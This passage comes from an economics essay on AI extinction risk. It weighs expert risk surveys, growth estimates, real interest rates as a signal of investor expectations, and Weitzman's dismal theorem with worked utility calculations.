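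The newest polls mostly show disagreement. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that a 10% chance within a decade seems reasonable.

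Researchers may not treat their own answers about extinction risk as a reason to stop. In the 2024 survey, 34% said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% preferred a slower one. Some of those who want more speed may think the benefits justify a 10% risk, and others may not take the 10% literally. The surveys show that many people who know the technology well take extinction seriously, but a planner can't use them to determine whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

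### The largest gains and the largest dangers come together

It is a mistake to combine the optimists' 10% growth with the surveys' 10% risk in one of Jones's formulas, because the two numbers describe different sets of possible futures. Many researchers allow for futures in which AI never becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, which lowers the average risk in the surveys. Machines that could make people ten times richer are more dangerous than weaker ones.

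Automated AI research is the clearest link between the gain and the danger, because it could produce explosive growth and many researchers also consider it a serious risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Anyone who shares the academics' doubts should also lower their estimate of the dangers that depend on such growth.

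Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out ordinary or transformative. The ordinary kind raises consumption by 10% and is safe. The transformative kind raises it tenfold but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The average risk is 10%. These are the expected utilities for γ = 2, where refusing AI gives 6:

| Calculation | Expected utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain paired with the average risk of 10% | 6.21 | Adopt |
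| Tenfold gain with its own risk of 20% | 5.52 | Refuse |
| Adopting AI without knowing which kind it is | 5.81 | Refuse |
| Adopting only if it turns out ordinary | 6.05 | Adopt the ordinary kind |

The first row makes the wrong decision look clearly right. The opposite mistake is to pair Acemoglu's 0.66% gain with a 10% risk of extinction, which makes building AI look absurdly reckless. The gain is an estimate for chatbots, whereas the extinction researchers fear would come from a different kind of machine.

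The gains and the danger may arrive at different times. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains but may bring the harm sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to cause it. An AI that is superhuman only at programming wouldn't make people rich, but someone could use it to attack the financial system. If a tenfold rise in consumption came 20 years after the danger, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 13.0% to 7.6% at a 3% discount rate.

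### What interest rates suggest

Investors have to guess about the future too, and they lose money when they get it wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish built a test on this in a 2023 essay, and later in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should therefore push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. With an annual extinction risk δ and expected growth g, the usual formula becomes

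r = ρ + δ + γ·g

The real interest rate is 3% if the rate of time preference (ρ) is 1%, the coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk. If everybody were sure of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%, or 21% with γ = 2. An annual extinction risk of 5% would add another five percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real interest rates with growth forecasts in many countries and found that long-term rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a guide to investors' expectations because an AI boom could raise both profits and interest rates, and higher rates would make future profits worth less today. At the end of 2022, 30-year US government bonds paid about 1.6% above inflation. The economists concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within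 30 years. In 2025, the same kind of bond paid roughly 2.5%.

These rates are good evidence that investors weren't nearly certain of either outcome. They are much weaker evidence against a 10% chance. A bond is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is dead, and little if everyone is so rich that another dollar hardly matters. If the probability of one or the other within 30 years is p, the bond loses roughly a share p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30:

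| Chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.74 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy can easily hide an effect of a third of a percentage point. If AI explained the whole rise in interest rates from 1.6% to 2.5%, that rise would imply a chance of about 24%, but rates rose for other reasons as well.

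Investors also might not act on such beliefs. A trader who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings afterwards, so the bet pays only if other investors become frightened first. Some people might respond to AI by saving more, because they fear losing their jobs or expect to live for centuries. If AI will bring products that nobody can buy today, even people who expect to be rich may want to save for them.

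Investment in AI is another sign of what investors expect. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, according to the Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026). Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5% of GDP. Current spending is therefore consistent with investors expecting AI to have an effect similar to that of electricity or the internet. But they might also expect much larger gains and hold back because they doubt that companies could keep the profits.

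### When nobody knows the probabilities

Some economists think very uncertain risks can make cost-benefit analysis unworkable. Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change in 2009, with what he called the dismal theorem. It applies to risks with fat tails, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. Uncertainty tends to have fat tails when people have few observations, because they can't rule out extreme outcomes.

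With γ = 2 and the constant dropped, the formula gives a utility of −1/c. Suppose consumption has a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 1% chance of falling to a hundredth, a 0.1% chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to expected utility, since 0.1 × 10, 0.01 × 100 and 0.001 × 1,000 all equal 1. The list never ends, so the expected loss is infinite, and a planner would give up almost everything to avoid it. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the one before, instead of ten times, the contributions would add up to only about −1.1.

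William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied that the infinite result depends on losses having no limit. In Jones's models, death counts as zero and an average American has a utility of 6, so nobody can lose more than 6 as long as nothing is worse than death. The disasters on the list have a total probability of 11.1%, so the expected loss from them is at most 0.67. Weitzman accepted that limiting the value of survival makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. A planner who counts all future generations sets a much higher limit, so Nordhaus and Pindyck's reply works best for a planner who counts only people alive now.

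Gains can cause the same problem. With log utility, even a one in a million chance of infinite consumption has infinite value, whereas a γ above 1 keeps that value finite. The calculation therefore makes sense only if utility has both an upper and a lower limit, and the evidence for γ comes from incomes far from either extreme.

Leigh discussed the problem in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He agreed that expected values are harder to use when nobody knows the probabilities, but argued that without cost-benefit analysis governments would have no disciplined way to weigh the loss from extinction. He saw Jones's case for large safety budgets as reaching a similar conclusion to Weitzman's theorem without depending on it, since Jones uses an ordinary value of life and a limited loss.

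Leigh also thinks uncertainty itself is a reason to spend more on prevention, because official estimates may be too low, people may have missed some dangers, and nobody can learn from an extinction. The first two reasons justify raising the estimate, but estimates can also be too high. For a single gamble that can't wait, uncertainty about the risk doesn't change the expected utility if the average risk stays the same. For example, with γ = 2, a tenfold gain has an expected utility of 6.21 whether the risk is known to be 10% or is equally likely to be zero or 20%.

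Uncertainty matters when people can learn more about the risk before they decide, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If researchers could find out whether the risk was zero or 20%, the planner would adopt the safe machine and refuse the dangerous one, and expected utility would rise to 6.45. Leigh's last reason is therefore the strongest, if researchers can find out the risk without running the machine.
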